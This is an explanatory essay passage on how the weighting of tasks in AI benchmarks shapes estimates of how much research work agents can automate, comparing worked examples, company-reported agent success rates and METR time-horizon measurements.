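An invented example shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. An AI system completes 90% of engineering tasks, 60% of the work of running experiments and 30% of planning tasks. A benchmark weights these activities 70%, 20% and 10%, while one researcher spends 40%, 20% and 40% of the week on them. The system's average completion rate is 78% with the benchmark's weights and 60% with the researcher's.

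| Activity | Completion rate | Benchmark's weight | Share of the researcher's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Running experiments | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Planning | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted result** | | **78%** | **60%** |

The AI system is the same in both columns. The result falls by 18 points because 30 points of weight shift from engineering to planning, where the completion rate is 60 points lower ($0.3 \times 60 = 18$). A planning share of 40% is high, but it might be realistic for a senior researcher if planning includes reading and discussion.

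The weights also affect which improvements look biggest to people who follow only the benchmark. If the system's completion rate for planning doubled to 60%, the benchmark score would rise by three points and this researcher's result by 12. If the system instead became perfect at engineering, the benchmark score would rise by seven points and the researcher's result by four.

Averaging also assumes that the activities are separate jobs. If a project needs one success at each activity and the three are independent, the system finishes it alone 16% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.3$), regardless of how many hours each activity takes. Perfect engineering would raise this to 18%, and perfect planning to 54%.

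### Harder versions of the same work

Companies now publish some success rates for AI agents on their own work, and the agents do better at monitoring than at coding. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI, whose agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training).

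Suppose one research engineer spends 80% of the time on inference code and 20% on training-run checks, and a colleague does the reverse. Weighted by hours, the agents' success rate would be 36% on the first engineer's work and 68% on the second's. Even the second engineer may not be able to hand the checks over to agents. If a run needs 40 checks, a 79% success rate means about eight failures, and one missed fault could waste days of computing. A false alarm would do much less harm, but the 79% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

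OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the source of the OpenAI figures, also has a section on how researchers spend their time. OpenAI is therefore well placed to weight its agents' success rates by hours.

Benchmarks test coding more than any other activity, yet agents fail at most of the hard coding tasks in this group, a problem that different weights can't solve. Overall, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. That is close to the 50% success rate in METR's definition of a time horizon, so the agents' horizon on OpenAI's own work would be roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

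*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, which he gives as about nine. Naam inferred the METR figures from models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But even a tenfold gap would matter a great deal to anyone using benchmarks to forecast the automation of research.

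METR's measurements could be right despite the gap. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher may give an agent two sentences about code that only the team understands. Staff may also count a working result as a failure if it isn't what they had in mind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar gap at another organisation, Epoch AI. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

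Human direction may account for part of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months before the November article and with the same main title, announced an automated "research intern". It could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and the 46% counts only tasks that agents finished unaided. OpenAI also said that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

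### Tests of research judgement

Researchers have begun to test some of the work that Chan and colleagues found missing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The task tests an important part of planning and is easy to score because someone has already tried both ideas. It doesn't test whether AI can come up with a good idea or recognise that neither idea is worth trying.

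METR's November update includes a more open-ended test, in which models design evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

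In another of METR's tests, models score philosophical arguments, and they still do worse than people. This task is closer to reviewing a colleague's reasoning than anything in RE-Bench or PaperBench, though a philosophical argument has no code or data to check.

There are only a few of these tasks, so it's hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR's staff also know what they need from an evaluation, which a model may have to guess. If the staff rated outsiders' designs in the same way, without knowing who wrote them, it would be clearer how much of the models' failure is due to poor judgement.

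Evaluators still base their conclusions about new models largely on engineering tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, based mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic, but limited this claim to verifiable tasks. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

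Other new benchmarks are closer to everyday research. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems. Tasks from real sessions should resemble researchers' computer work more closely than invented tasks do, but they would still miss a conversation in which two people agree to drop a project. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences, but its tasks still start from a finished paper.

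### Should a benchmark follow researchers' hours?

To estimate how much time AI could save, a benchmark needs to weight tasks by the hours researchers spend on them. If it leaves out meetings and reading, its score can't show how much of the week AI could take over. For this reason, one of Owen's interviewees suggested tracking researchers' time before designing any tests. Hours are also easier to measure than importance. Two researchers may disagree about whether choosing a question matters more than getting the code right, but a good time log can be used to check how long each task took.

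The best argument against weighting tasks by hours is that short activities can determine whether a project succeeds. If Ines picks a test that can't detect the effect of duplicate pages, the choice takes five minutes and wastes the week, but weights based on hours would give it almost no weight. PaperBench avoids this by weighting requirements by importance. However, each paper's rubric took several weeks of work and the help of an author who already knew which results mattered, and nobody knows that at the start of a new project.

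Agents may also not need some of the hours that researchers now spend. In PaperBench, the human participants' scores rose slowly at first, and Starace and colleagues suggest that the participants were still digesting the paper. An agent can read a paper in seconds, so a benchmark that weighted reading by its share of human working time would reward AI for saving time it never needed. The same could apply to meetings if agents can share all their information. But people who use agents spend more time checking results, so a benchmark based on how researchers spent their time in 2024 would give checking too little weight.

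Some tests also have a different purpose. RE-Bench was meant to give early warning of AI that could do an expert's whole job. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents do much worse than experts under the same conditions, they probably can't automate the experts' work. This reasoning doesn't require a representative sample of tasks, because one essential task that AI can't do rules out full automation. A test with this purpose can sensibly focus on the suspected bottleneck, even if people spend only two hours a month on it.

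This reasoning works only while agents fail. An agent that succeeds at every task in the test may still be unable to automate the whole job, because the job may include something harder that nobody tested. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The clearest weakness appeared in a separate, more open-ended research task, where the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.
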